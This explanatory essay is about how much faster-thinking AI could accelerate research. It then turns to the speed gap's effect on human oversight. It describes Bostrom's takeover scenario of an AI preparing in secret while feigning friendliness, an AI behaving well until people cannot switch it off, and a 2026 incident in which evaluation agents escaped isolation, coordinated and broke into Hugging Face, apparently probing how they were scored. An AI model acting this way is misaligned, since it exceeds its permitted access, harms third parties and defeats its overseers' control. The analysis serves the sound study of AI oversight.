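This is Amdahl's law. However large s becomes, the overall speedup never exceeds 1/p.

| Fraction that stays slow (p) | Speedup at s = 10 | At s = 1,000 | At s = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |

Faster thinking soon adds little to a project's overall speed. If a fraction p of the project's time goes to physical work that can't be sped up, and a mind thinks s times faster than a human, the project reaches half its maximum speedup when s = (1 − p)/p. This is only 9 for p = 0.1 and 99 for p = 0.01. A ten-year project with p = 0.1 contains nine years of thinking. A mind at s = 1,000,000 finishes that thinking in under five minutes, then waits a year for the physical work.

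Medicine is hard to speed up this way. Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, with one year of reading, design and analysis, two years of experiments on cells and animals, and seven years of trials in people. If only the first year speeds up, p is 0.9 and the drug arrives after nine years. If robots also do the cell and animal experiments ten times faster, it arrives after 7.2 years.

Shorter trials would make far more difference. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic and used to work in biology, points out that mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 won approval in nine months. With trials that short, the drug in the example would take less than a year. A mind that wants medicines sooner should therefore care much more about p than about its own speed.

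### "Thinkism"

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, made this objection in 2008 without the formula. In *Thinkism*, an essay on his blog The Technium, he uses the title word for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. He criticizes a scenario much like Yudkowsky's, in which a new AI works out how to design proteins within hours, orders some by email and has its first nanoscale device two days later. Kelly says "not much" would happen the day after such an AI appeared.

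He argues that nobody could find out how cells age by reading everything biologists have published, because the necessary data don't exist yet. Experiments on living things take days, months or years, and thinking faster doesn't speed up a cell's metabolism. Even if physicists became a thousand times smarter, they would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. A simulated cell could run very fast, but someone would still have to check it against real cells, and those experiments would take as long as they do now.

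All of this shows that Kelly is right that p is greater than zero. But he never estimates p, and his conclusion that readers can "relax" depends on its size. He also hopes that AI will accelerate discovery significantly. If p were 0.1, fifty years of medical research could take five, which is far from instant but would still be the fastest progress in the history of medicine.

Part of the scenario he mocked has also held up fairly well. AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, predicts protein shapes so well that it earned its creators a share of a Nobel Prize. It still depended on slow experiments, because it learned from protein structures that experimenters had spent decades measuring. But researchers can now often use a prediction where they once needed a new measurement.

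Amodei considers how much difference intelligence would make if there were millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields and works 10 to 100 times faster than a person. He thinks that research with plenty of intelligence would gain little from more because it would run short of other things, just as an air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots. Experiments take time, some data are missing, and some systems are too chaotic to predict. Human laws and habits also slow progress, and nothing can break the laws of physics.

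He guesses that AI could fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. Under Amdahl's law, a tenfold speedup corresponds to p = 0.1 if the thinking takes almost no time. He is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical about 100 years of progress in one. Both would be speedups of about a hundredfold or more, but a decade has room for several experiments in a row, each building on the last, and a single year may not.

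Amodei bases his tenfold figure on the history of biology. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of all progress in the field. A small number of people make these discoveries, often more than one each, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or long experiments. Many of the discoveries also could have come earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

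*Think Twice* (2013), a blog post replying to Kelly, gives much older examples. The ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had everything they needed to make a hot-air balloon, yet nobody is known to have flown one until 1783. People also ground lenses for some two thousand years before anyone combined them into a good microscope.

These examples show that missing ideas can delay progress for a long time, but they exaggerate how much faster a better thinker would have been. Researchers spent some of the 25 years before CRISPR became a tool on experiments to learn what it does in bacteria. We also pick the examples knowing which ideas worked. A biologist in 1990 would have had thousands of curious facts about bacteria to choose from, and thinking about all of them would have produced many plausible ideas that only experiments could rule out.

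Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect much of the delay to come after the research is finished, because they argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that people and organisations take a long time to adopt new technology. Genewein and colleagues summarise the possibility they raise as an AI whose effects are profound but no larger than those of the internet or smartphones, and slow enough for societies to adapt. On this view, p should include the years between a working invention and its widespread use. Amodei agrees that social obstacles have held back nuclear power and supersonic flight, but thinks medicine is different because doctors and patients generally use new drugs once they exist.

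### A message from the stars

Yudkowsky argued in his 2008 short story *That Alien Message* that careful thought can get far more out of a little data than people expect. The story is set on an Earth where one person in a thousand has Einstein's talent. One night, stars across the galaxy begin to brighten or dim, one every second, timed so that the pattern makes sense only from Earth. The changes can be read as binary digits that fill a grid of 512 by 256 cells with 32 bits in each, about four million bits in all. The grid takes a month and a half to arrive, and a second one follows after a ten-year gap.

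In the meantime, scientists have developed two main theories. One is that the grid is a picture of objects in five-dimensional space. The other is that it encodes a cellular automaton, a pattern that changes by fixed rules. The second grid fits the five-dimensional theory and rules out the known versions of the cellular automaton theory. The scientists have to revise their laws of motion substantially after the third grid, but by the fifth they can predict almost exactly what they will see.

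The grids turn out to be frames of a video, and the people are living in a computer simulation run by slow, rather dim aliens. Over many millennia the people work out how the aliens think, persuade them to provide internet access, and read their physics papers. They then order something like proteins from alien laboratories and pay an unsuspecting alien to mix the vials. Between the aliens' first attempts to communicate and the end of the story, three days pass for the aliens and half a billion years for the people.

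If half a billion years pass in three days, s is about 60 billion. The ten years between grids would then last about five milliseconds for the aliens, roughly the interval between frames in a video at 200 frames per second. But heat would already be prohibitive at a sixtieth of that speed. A mind at s = 1,000,000 watching ordinary video at 30 frames per second would have about nine subjective hours for each frame. Those hours would be much use only if one mind could take the place of the story's whole civilisation.

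Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used his evidence very inefficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity by the third frame, though it might consider Newton's laws more likely. He thinks the limit on what anyone can infer from data is very far away. On average, one bit can rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability, so twenty maximally informative bits are enough to pick one out of a million equally likely hypotheses. The basic laws of physics take little space to write down, so a single frame with four million bits might seem more than enough to identify them.

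### What three frames of an apple leave out

Titotal replied in 2023 that most of those bits would be useless. A 400-megapixel camera shows no more than a cheap one if the lens cap is on. Three frames could suggest that the apple falls with constant acceleration, but the two-thousandth frame would add almost nothing.

The webcam footage also wouldn't show the two falling apples drifting together, although Newton's law implies that all objects attract each other. If each apple weighs 100 grams and they are half a metre apart, the force between them is about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons. In ten seconds it would move each apple by about a nanometre. (Titotal's figure is roughly ten times smaller because of an arithmetic error.) A gentle breeze pushes on an apple several billion times harder. The footage would therefore look like evidence against Newton's law.

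Many other explanations would fit the same frames. The camera might be on an accelerating spaceship, or the ground might pull on everything with a constant force. When Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between objects in a laboratory in 1798, he needed balls weighing about 160 kilograms, an extremely sensitive balance and an enclosure to keep out the air. As Titotal puts it, "This type of experiment cannot be conducted by accident." Telling Einstein's theory apart from Newton's is even harder. One of the first clues was a drift in Mercury's orbit of about a hundredth of a degree per century.

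Titotal then reveals that the pictures of the apple and the grass came from computer animations. The programs that produced them contained neither Newton's law of gravity nor general relativity, so any mind that deduced either theory from the pictures would have been wrong about the world they showed.

Titotal and Yudkowsky are partly arguing about different claims. Yudkowsky said the mind would consider general relativity, while Titotal mainly disputes that it would think the theory likely. A mind that knew enough mathematics could well write down Einstein's equations before seeing an apple. But it would also write down a vast number of other equations, and it couldn't build anything useful until it knew which of them were true.

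In a related thought experiment, Genewein and colleagues imagine training a modern AI model on as much text as today's models get, but only on what people knew before Newton. They think it highly improbable that the model could reason its way to general relativity without the concepts of calculus or electromagnetism. One of them, Alexander Lerchner, believes that AI systems trained on human concepts may be unable to form fundamentally new ones. If he is right, running such a system faster wouldn't fix the problem. The concern doesn't apply to a sped-up copy of a human mind, though, since people have formed fundamentally new concepts before.

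None of this matters much for known physics, because an AI can look up general relativity in an encyclopedia. The question is how well fast thinking would work on things nobody knows yet, and many of the most valuable ones are about cells, diseases and materials.

### Noisy and complex systems

The laws of physics apply everywhere and can be stated briefly, whereas a cell contains thousands of kinds of molecules whose behaviour depends on the accidents of evolution. A mind could know all the relevant physics and still be unable to tell which of two similar proteins a bacterium uses for a particular job without data about that bacterium.

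Much of the data biologists already have isn't suitable. Amodei, who used to measure large numbers of proteins in cells, says such data leave out a great deal, including which type of cell the proteins came from and where in the cell they were. He thinks biology is short of clear data more than of data in general, because so much else happens at the same time as the effect a researcher wants to see.

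More data of the same kind may not help. Whatever researchers measure is a mixture:

measured difference = true effect + bias + noise

With n independent measurements, random noise shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, but bias stays the same. Suppose a drug lowers patients' risk of dying by two percentage points, and doctors tend to give it to healthier patients, whose risk is already five points lower. Hospital records will then show a difference of about seven points. Going from a thousand records to a billion would make this estimate much more precise, but it would still overstate the drug's effect by about five points.

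A clever analyst can correct for anything the hospitals recorded, such as age. If the doctors were going by how ill a patient looked, and nobody recorded it, the analyst can only guess. A mind at s = 1,000,000 with the same records would have the same problem, which is much like that of the breeze around the apples. A trial that assigns the drug at random removes the bias, but it takes as long as the patients take to get better or die.

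Chaotic systems are also hard to predict because small errors in measuring their starting conditions grow exponentially. If errors double every day, measuring those conditions a thousand times more precisely extends a useful forecast by only about ten days. Thinking faster doesn't make the measurements more precise, so Amodei expects even very powerful AI to predict such systems only slightly further ahead than people can now.

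In *Can AI Solve Science?*, Wolfram argues that predicting what many systems will do takes about as much computation as the systems themselves carry out. He calls this computational irreducibility and thinks it limits AI as much as it limits us.

Even if a mind couldn't skip any steps in working out what a physical system will do, it could still go through them quickly. If a system is small enough, a computer can simulate all its steps faster than they happen in nature. It can't do this for larger systems, such as a drop of water simulated atom by atom, but many questions don't require that much detail.

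### Fewer rounds and shorter ones

Amdahl's law treats p as fixed, but a fast mind doesn't have to do a project in the same way as everyone else. Research usually proceeds in rounds, in which someone thinks, runs an experiment, and thinks again about the result. Let R be the number of rounds, D the thinking time in each round at human speed, and L the time each experiment takes. The whole project then takes

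R × (L + D/s)

As s grows, this approaches R × L. Suppose a project has 40 rounds, each with a month of thinking and a month-long experiment. At human speed it takes 80 months, and at s = 1,000 it takes about 40. If the mind also used its extra thinking time to cut the number of rounds to 10 and the length of each experiment to a week, the project would take about ten weeks, roughly 1/35 of the time it takes at human speed.

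One way to reduce R is to choose better experiments. *Think Twice* suggests that a higher intelligence might learn from ten experiments what a lesser one learns from a thousand. We can test this claim with the limit Yudkowsky described. A yes-or-no experiment provides one bit of information if both results are equally likely. If the researcher can predict the result with 90% confidence, the experiment provides only 0.47 bits on average, and at 99.9% confidence only 0.011 bits.

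If researchers are testing compounds of which one in a thousand works, a thousand experiments provide about 11 bits of information. Eleven perfectly chosen experiments could provide as much, so the claim is just about possible in that case. But if the researchers can usually predict their results nine times out of ten, perfect choices would only halve the number of experiments they need. A perfectly chosen experiment also has an even chance of either result, and there may be no practical experiment like that, since researchers can't test half of all possible drugs at once by mixing them together.

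Another way is to run many experiments in parallel. *Think Twice* describes a machine that tests 1,536 compounds at once, using 23 nanolitres of each, and hypothetical warehouses full of such machines. Testing a million unrelated compounds would take one machine 652 runs instead of a million separate experiments, so the gain is almost the full 1,536-fold.

The gain is much smaller when each experiment depends on the last. Suppose someone wants to find the dose at which a drug starts to work, to within a thousandth of the possible range. They could test the middle of the range, then the middle of the remaining half, and so on, which takes ten experiments in a row. The machine can test 1,536 doses at once and finish in a single round. It runs over a thousand times as many experiments at once, but gets the answer only ten times sooner. This may still be worthwhile for a fast mind that can afford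 the machines.

*Think Twice* also cites the Second World War as evidence that research can speed up a lot even if experiments take just as long. It lists radar, jet aircraft, ballistic missiles, nuclear weapons and general-purpose computers, and guesses that the rate of innovation tripled or quadrupled. The list is generous, since radar and the jet engine both existed before the war. But the general point seems right, because the Manhattan Project pursued several ways of making bomb material at once instead of waiting to see which would work. AI researchers with large resources could do this routinely.

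### How short can an experiment be?

Small experiments are sometimes faster. *Think Twice* proposes dropping a diamond grain the size of a cell in a tiny vacuum chamber instead of dropping weights from the Leaning Tower of Pisa. Without air resistance, a fall of 56 metres takes 3.4 seconds and a fall of one millimetre takes 14 milliseconds. The small experiment is therefore about 240 times faster, and thousands of chambers would fit in one room.

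Making an experiment smaller doesn't speed it up if chemistry or growth sets its pace. A bacterium that divides every 20 minutes in a large dish also takes 20 minutes in a small one. For the same reason, automated laboratories shorten only part of an experiment. If a technician spends an hour preparing cells that then need a day to grow, a robot a hundred times faster than the technician cuts the total from 25 hours to just over 24. The robot can also work through nights and weekends and prepare many more experiments at once.

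Sometimes a faster process can replace a slow one. Amodei mentions tests on cells that could replace experiments on live animals, and *Think Twice* suggests building networks of chemicals that imitate a cell but react more quickly. Kelly points out that somebody has to check such substitutes against the original at the original's pace, but they don't have to check every use. Suppose a project needs 100 month-long animal experiments in a row, which would take over eight years. If the first five show that a one-day test on cells gives the same answer, cell tests can replace the other 95 and finish in about three months, so the whole project takes about eight months.

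The same applies to simulations. Once engineers had tested the laws of mechanics on enough structures, they could design new bridges largely by calculation. *Think Twice* predicts that fast minds will model one part of nature after another in this way, running each verified model millions of times faster than the real thing. How far this can go depends on how closely new cases resemble those already tested. For example, a cell test that correctly predicted the effects of 100 drugs on the liver could miss a drug that damages the heart.

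Trials in people are often the slowest step. Amodei thinks that a lot of their slowness comes from testing drugs that barely work. As a rule of thumb, a trial that compares two groups needs about

n = 16/d²

patients in each, where d is the average effect of the drug divided by the typical variation between patients. A weak drug with d = 0.1 needs 1,600 patients in each group, and a very effective one with d = 0.8 needs only 25. If fast thinking led to better drugs, trials could be smaller and regulators could often decide sooner.

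Safety testing is harder to speed up. To be 95% confident that a side effect harms fewer than one patient in 1,000, doctors have to give the drug to about 3,000 people and see no cases. They can treat all 3,000 at once if they find enough volunteers. But if a side effect takes five years to appear, the trial has to last five years, however effective the drug is. Drugs against ageing have a similar problem, because their benefits take decades to show. Amodei hopes for a reliable measure of how fast a person is ageing, which could show within a short trial whether a drug works. Researchers would need long-term data to confirm that the measure predicts how long people live, though stored samples from old studies might help.

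### What happens when the experiments are digital

The Bun port suggests that p is well above zero even in software, where there are no cells or patients to wait for. More than half of the port's 11 days went on running tests and fixing the problems they revealed. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied software development more broadly and found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but releases by only 30%.

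Amdahl's law is a simple way to reconcile the two figures. If coding became 2.8 times as fast and nothing else changed, a 30% rise in releases would mean coding had been about 36% of the work. The rest would be tasks such as deciding what to build, reviewing changes and testing. Even instant coding would then raise releases by only 56%. The estimate is crude, because 180% is the largest figure the researchers found and more activity doesn't always mean the same code took less time.

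In software, however, most of the remaining delay comes from people and from other programs. AI systems could learn to do more of the reviewing and testing, and better programs could run the tests faster. The 64% in this example is therefore much less fixed than the day that cells need to grow.

AI research shows a similar gap between single tasks and the whole. Anthropic's June 2026 report *When AI builds itself* describes a speedup of about 52 times on one task involving training code. But the company's September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a document on the model's abilities and risks, finds no sustained doubling of the overall pace of progress. If part of the research had become 52 times faster and the whole less than twice as fast, the other part must originally have taken at least 49% of the time.

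That calculation assumes the 52-fold gain is typical of the tasks AI can do, which is unlikely. Companies tend to report tasks with a clear measure of success, and models do especially well on those because they can try many versions and keep the best. If the typical gain is smaller, AI could already be helping with nearly all of the work. For example, speeding up 90% of the work by a factor of two would make the whole only 1.8 times faster.

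### Is computing power the bottleneck?

AI researchers test most of their ideas by training models, which occupies many chips for a long time. Genewein and colleagues point out that digital researchers would still have to run larger and larger experiments and wait for the results, even if they thought at superhuman speed. An organisation with enough computers could increase its number of AI researchers twentyfold within hours by starting more copies, but the chips running those copies would be unavailable for experiments.

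How much this matters depends on whether thinking can replace experiments, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution. Let K be the computing power for experiments and T the amount of thinking, each compared with its present level, and suppose that both are equally important today. A common formula for the rate of progress is then

progress = (½Kʳ + ½Tʳ)^(1/r), with r = 1 − 1/e

where e is the elasticity. (At e = 1 the formula becomes √(K × T).) The table shows what happens if thinking increases a thousandfold and computing power stays the same.

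| How easily thinking replaces experiments | Elasticity (e) | Rate of progress |
|---|---|---|
| With difficulty | 0.5 | 2 times faster |
| Moderately well | 1 | 32 times faster |
| Easily | 2 | 266 times faster |

The top row matches Amdahl's law with p = 0.5. If e is below 1, progress has a ceiling that more thinking can't raise, and if e is 1 or above, there is no ceiling. Some researchers expect AI to improve itself explosively without extra chips, which requires e to be high enough, while sceptics tend to think it is low.

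Researchers can often predict how a large model will perform by training a series of small ones, because performance tends to improve with size along a regular curve. More careful thought can also produce more efficient training methods, which let the same chips run more experiments. But Genewein and colleagues note that performance sometimes departs from these curves. A method that works in small models may fail in large ones, and finding out requires training a large one. As the largest models grow, a fixed number of chips can also run fewer experiments at that size.

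Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) tried to estimate the elasticity from the spending and staffing of four AI companies. The basic version of their model implied that computing power and researchers could easily replace each other, but a version that accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments implied that they could not. With so few companies and only about a decade of data, it is hard to say which version is right. The data also come from researchers who all worked at human speed, and nobody has yet observed a research team whose thinking sped up a thousandfold while its experiments did not.

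If computing power turns out to be the bottleneck, AI researchers will have to wait for more or better chips. Designing the chips could be very fast, but making a batch takes about three months. A research programme that needed new chips at every step could take at most four steps a year, whether its researchers ran at s = 1,000 or s = 1,000,000.

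## What would a speed gap do to human control?

The people who supervise an AI read, meet and sleep at the same pace however fast the system runs, so a fast mind could make a plan, see how people react and change the plan many times between two human decisions. The table converts some ordinary gaps in supervision into subjective time.

| Gap in supervision | At s = 50 | At s = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
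| Half an hour to answer an urgent alert | 25 hours | 3 weeks |
| A night (8 hours) | 17 days | 11 months |
| A weekend (64 hours) | 4 months | 7 years |
| Three months between board meetings | 12 years | 250 years |

Accounts of AI catastrophe depend on these gaps. *Superintelligence 8*, another post from the reading group on Bostrom's book, summarises his takeover scenario in four phases. Researchers build an early AI, the AI takes over its own improvement, it prepares in secret while pretending to be friendly, and then it acts openly. At human speed the secret phase might take five years, which would give people many chances to notice. At s = 1,000, five years of planning would take less than two days, although any physical preparations would take just as long.

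Constant supervision would close the gaps, but it would need a lot of people. If checking a piece of work takes a tenth as long as doing it, one mind at s = 1,000 would keep 100 reviewers busy around the clock, which would require about 440 people working ordinary hours.

### Fast, medium and slow takeoffs

Bostrom calls the change from human-level AI to superintelligence a takeoff and sorts takeoffs by how long they last in clock time. A slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a medium one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. Sandberg explains the categories by what people have time to do. In a slow takeoff, they can debate, pass laws and correct their mistakes. In a medium one, they can't deliberate for long but can carry out plans they made in advance, which Sandberg calls "cached" actions. In a fast one, events move too quickly for human decisions to matter, though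 an automatic shutdown set up beforehand might still work.

The speed of a takeoff is different from the speedup factor, because even very fast minds may have to wait months for each new batch of chips. In the 2014 book, Bostrom writes the rate of improvement as a fraction:

rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Faster minds supply more effort but don't necessarily lower recalcitrance. Bostrom thought recalcitrance might be low around human level, partly because a machine that could understand text could quickly read everything on the internet. Language models have since read much of the internet while still far below human level at many tasks, so this jump has already happened.

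*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* argues that intelligence may not be a single quantity and that a takeover needs many separate skills, such as hacking, strategy and persuasion. It considers a quick takeoff highly unlikely for a system that has them all. Faster hardware would improve all of an existing mind's skills at once, but someone would have to make that hardware first.

### When the controller is too slow

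Sandberg describes two speed gaps that faster computing creates. The cybernetic gap is between a system and whatever controls it, and the ethical gap is between a system and the people who decide its goals. Drone pilots face the ethical gap because better equipment makes them the slowest part of the system, but they are morally responsible for their decisions and need time to make them.

A speed gap doesn't require an intelligent machine. A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Moscow and Washington, just long enough for the two governments to talk by phone after an accidental launch. A missile flying between Islamabad and Delhi takes five minutes.

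We can estimate how much delay a controller can afford. Suppose that a problem, if nobody does anything, grows by a factor of 2.7 in a time G. A controller pushes back in proportion to the size of the problem, but each correction arrives a time D late. Control theory shows that the controller can bring the problem under control only if

D < G

When D is longer than this, pushing harder doesn't help, because the controller is reacting to old information and overshoots.

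Suppose the errors in an office's accounts grow 2.7-fold every month unless someone deals with them. A manager who responds within a week can cope. If the same office ran at s = 1,000, the errors would grow that much every 44 minutes, and about 230 of these periods could pass before the manager responded.

Control can fail suddenly as a system speeds up. Sandberg gives the example of an empire, which loses a province if its soldiers take longer to arrive than the rebels take to raise an army. Empires dealt with this by letting local governors respond on their own. The equivalent for a fast AI would be an automatic controller, which would itself need supervision.

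A fast system can also go wrong when every part works as intended. Sandberg calls this emergence, and the best-documented example comes from the stock market.

### The flash crash of May 2010

According to Sandberg, delays in automated trading fell from seconds at the turn of the century to milliseconds in 2010. On 6 May of that year, US share prices fell by 5 or 6% within minutes and then recovered almost as quickly. Two US regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, reconstructed the crash in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*.

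At 2:32 in the afternoon, an investment company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. Its target selling rate was 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders bought some of the contracts and began selling them to one another. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster. It finished in about 20 minutes, whereas an earlier sale of similar size had taken more than five hours.

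In one 14-second period, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. At 2:45:28 a safeguard at the futures exchange automatically stopped trading for five seconds. Futures prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to rise, but many individual shares were still falling, and some sold for a penny. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% higher or lower than a few moments before.

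Five seconds is far too short for people to work out what is happening, but it was long enough for buyers to return. The regulators took almost five months to publish their explanation. An automatic stop can therefore work even if nobody understands the problem yet, as long as stopping is safe.

Johnson and colleagues (2013), in *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*, looked for price movements too brief for anyone to react to. They counted a crash whenever a share's price fell at least ten times in a row, by more than 0.8% in total, within 1.5 seconds, and a spike whenever it rose in the same way. In US data from 2006 to early 2011, they found 18,520 crashes and spikes, or about 14 per trading day. For comparison, they note that a chess grandmaster takes about 0.65 seconds just to realise that the king is in danger.

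Events lasting less than about a second, too short for people to take part in, followed a different pattern from longer ones. Johnson and colleagues suggest that when many programs choose from only a few strategies and have little time to process information, large numbers of them do the same thing at once. But Golub, Keane and Poon (2012) blamed many such events on a type of order that sweeps through several exchanges at once, and on the rules that allow it. If they are right, a single large order could cause a crash without any complicated interaction between machines. Under either explanation, these events happened too fast for a person watching the screen to stop them.

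After the 2010 crash, US regulators expanded automatic trading halts. If a share stays at the edge of its permitted price range for 15 seconds, trading in it stops for five minutes. If the S&P 500 index falls 7% in a day, all US share trading usually stops for 15 minutes.

Sandberg points out that a halt's usefulness depends on the measurement that triggers it. A poor trigger causes false alarms, misses real trouble, or both. On 24 August 2015 the rules produced almost 1,300 trading halts, many of them in funds that were hard to price because other trading had stopped. A halt can also miss dangers its designers didn't think of, such as a gradual change in how prices move together, and so give people false security.

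### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills in what it intended to be a closed environment. The agents were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol and of an unreleased research model. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report.

| Date in 2026 (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
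| 27 June | An alert leads OpenAI staff to the evaluation, but those on call advise that it need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff find signs of a serious compromise and take the affected service offline |
| 7 July | The hacking evaluations resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A new alert reaches OpenAI |
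| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI staff start stopping the evaluations |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the break-in |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

Hugging Face did not know whose agents had carried out the attack when it disclosed it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face a day later, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

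*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is by Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

### How much of the delay was speed?

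The amount of work that agents can do without supervision is roughly

unsupervised work = number of agents × speed of each × time until someone stops them

The third factor was large for reasons that had little to do with speed. OpenAI's staff received an alert two weeks before the break-in and found a serious compromise six days before it. The agents first obtained internal data from Hugging Face early on 11 July, and OpenAI began stopping the evaluations eight and a half days later. More than 97% of that period passed before the alert on 19 July, while OpenAI didn't know that its own agents were responsible. It probably wouldn't have known even if they had worked much more slowly.

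OpenAI estimates, in hindsight, that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. Wijk and colleagues did not check this estimate. If the estimate is right, better monitoring would have given people enough time to act even though the agents were fast.

The agents seem to have produced so much mostly because there were so many of them. The 70,000 messages and files average about 58 per agent over five days. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) gives daily counts of the attackers' actions, which total about 17,600. On the busiest day, 11 July, they took 7,677 actions, or one every 11 seconds. That is only about 11 for each of 700 agents. The true counts are higher, because Hugging Face could count only the actions it recovered, and they leave out the large amount of thinking the agents did between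 actions. But a few dozen skilled people working in shifts could probably have sent commands at the recorded rate.

OpenAI gave a similar explanation in a conference talk, saying that the agents used "their concurrency and parallelism to move quite rapidly" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

Speed mattered more over the weekend of Saturday 11 July. By Willison's account, the agents went from a first foothold in Hugging Face's systems to administrator access across several clusters of computers in under 13 hours. At a tenth of the pace, the same progress would have taken more than five days, and staff returning on Monday would have found the break-in less than half finished. We can't tell whether slower agents or fewer of them would have made the bigger difference. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches someone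 within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend delayed its response.

The clearest case of agents acting between two human decisions occurred on the afternoon of 19 July. OpenAI's staff took five and a half hours from the alert to the first shutdown, and the company's timeline lists eight further steps by the agents in that time, mostly against OpenAI's own systems. For a mind at s = 1,000, those hours would have lasted almost eight months.

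### Power without hands

A fast mind might be able to gain power over people without nanoscale manipulators. *Superintelligence 8* lists six "superpowers" that Bostrom thinks would help an AI take control: strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research, making money and improving its own intelligence. An AI could use most of these through a network connection, and pay or persuade people to do physical work.

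The break-in supports part of this argument. Agents that were probably not much faster than people, at least individually, got into another company's systems without any physical tools. But they were a long way from controlling Hugging Face, let alone anything larger. Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation scored them, so the incident provides little evidence about what agents seeking power could achieve.

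Money may be a weaker route than it looks. A commenter on *Superintelligence 8* worried about a trading AI that acquires trillions of dollars. Another replied that the world would shut the stock markets first and make people trade on paper. The exchanges canceled trades in 2010, which supports the reply because it shows that a trader keeps its profits only if other people accept them. But those trades were obviously absurd, and if an AI grew rich slowly through many companies, its gains might look like ordinary success. A later comment in the thread describes an AI that runs a shipping business as a bigger worry, because it would know how to deal with the physical world.

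The computer scientist Ernest Davis, quoted in the post, doubts that a large gain in intelligence necessarily brings a large gain in power. Bostrom had compared the gap between a superintelligence and a human to the gap between a human and a mouse. Davis asks whether an elephant and a mouse might be the better comparison, since elephants have much bigger brains than mice but don't rule over them. He adds that brains grew much more before humans appeared than afterwards, but that the earlier growth brought no similar gain in power.

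Several commenters thought that people became powerful more by storing knowledge and passing it on than by being clever as individuals. One pointed out that human abilities have grown enormously in the past 20,000 years, although human intelligence has hardly changed. This weakens Bostrom's argument from brain size, but it isn't very reassuring about a speed superintelligence. Such a mind would start with the knowledge people have already stored, and at s = 1,000, a few months would give it centuries of subjective time to add more.

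### Switches, defenders and speed limits

Critics can answer that fast minds depend on chips, repairs and electricity, which people supply at human speed and can cut off. To become independent, a mind would have to secure its own supply of all three, and new factories and power stations take years to build. These delays would seem far longer to the mind than to people, who would have weeks and months to notice what it was doing.

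The off switch is useful only if someone decides to use it and knows which machines to turn off. OpenAI began stopping the evaluations on 19 July. By 23 July, staff had reported that everything running on that family of research models was shut down, but they found and shut down another version on 29 July. The shutdown took ten days inside a single company, with no sign that the models were trying to hide. Copies on someone else's computers would be harder to find. A patient mind might also behave well until people depended on it too much to turn it off.

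Defenders can use fast automation too. Sandberg notes that if a controller speeds up as much as the system it controls, nothing changes. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that AI-based monitoring first detected the intrusion. Other AI agents then analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days.

Hugging Face first tried to get this help from leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. The company then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download), on its own computers. Attackers don't have to obey such filters, so defenders with equally good technology may still react more slowly unless they prepare in advance.

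People could also limit a mind's speed. Suppose that a mind does W subjective hours of work, then pauses while reviewers spend C clock hours checking it. Overall, it works

W / (W/s + C)

times faster than a person. If it does 40 subjective hours of work between checks and each check takes an hour, a mind at s = 1,000 works 38 times faster than a person. A mind at s = 1,000,000 would work only 40 times faster, because nearly all the time goes on checking. People can keep control of a very fast mind in this way, but they lose most of its speed.

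### Who guards the guards, and who slows down first?

An automatic guard can respond as quickly as the system it watches, but people have to trust the guard. Wijk and colleagues faced this problem when they investigated the break-in. There was too much material for them to read, so they gave much of the analysis to "often-unreliable AI agents". But a guard only has to recognise danger and stop the work, so it could be a simpler program than the system it watches, and people could understand it better.

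Even a good guard can raise too many alarms. Suppose it checks a million actions a day and wrongly flags one in a thousand. If a person needs half an hour to look into each alarm, the guard creates 500 hours of work a day, enough for over 60 people. If the system ran ten times as fast, it would need over 600. Staff with that many alarms would be tempted to dismiss them quickly, and could miss a real warning that looked like all the others.

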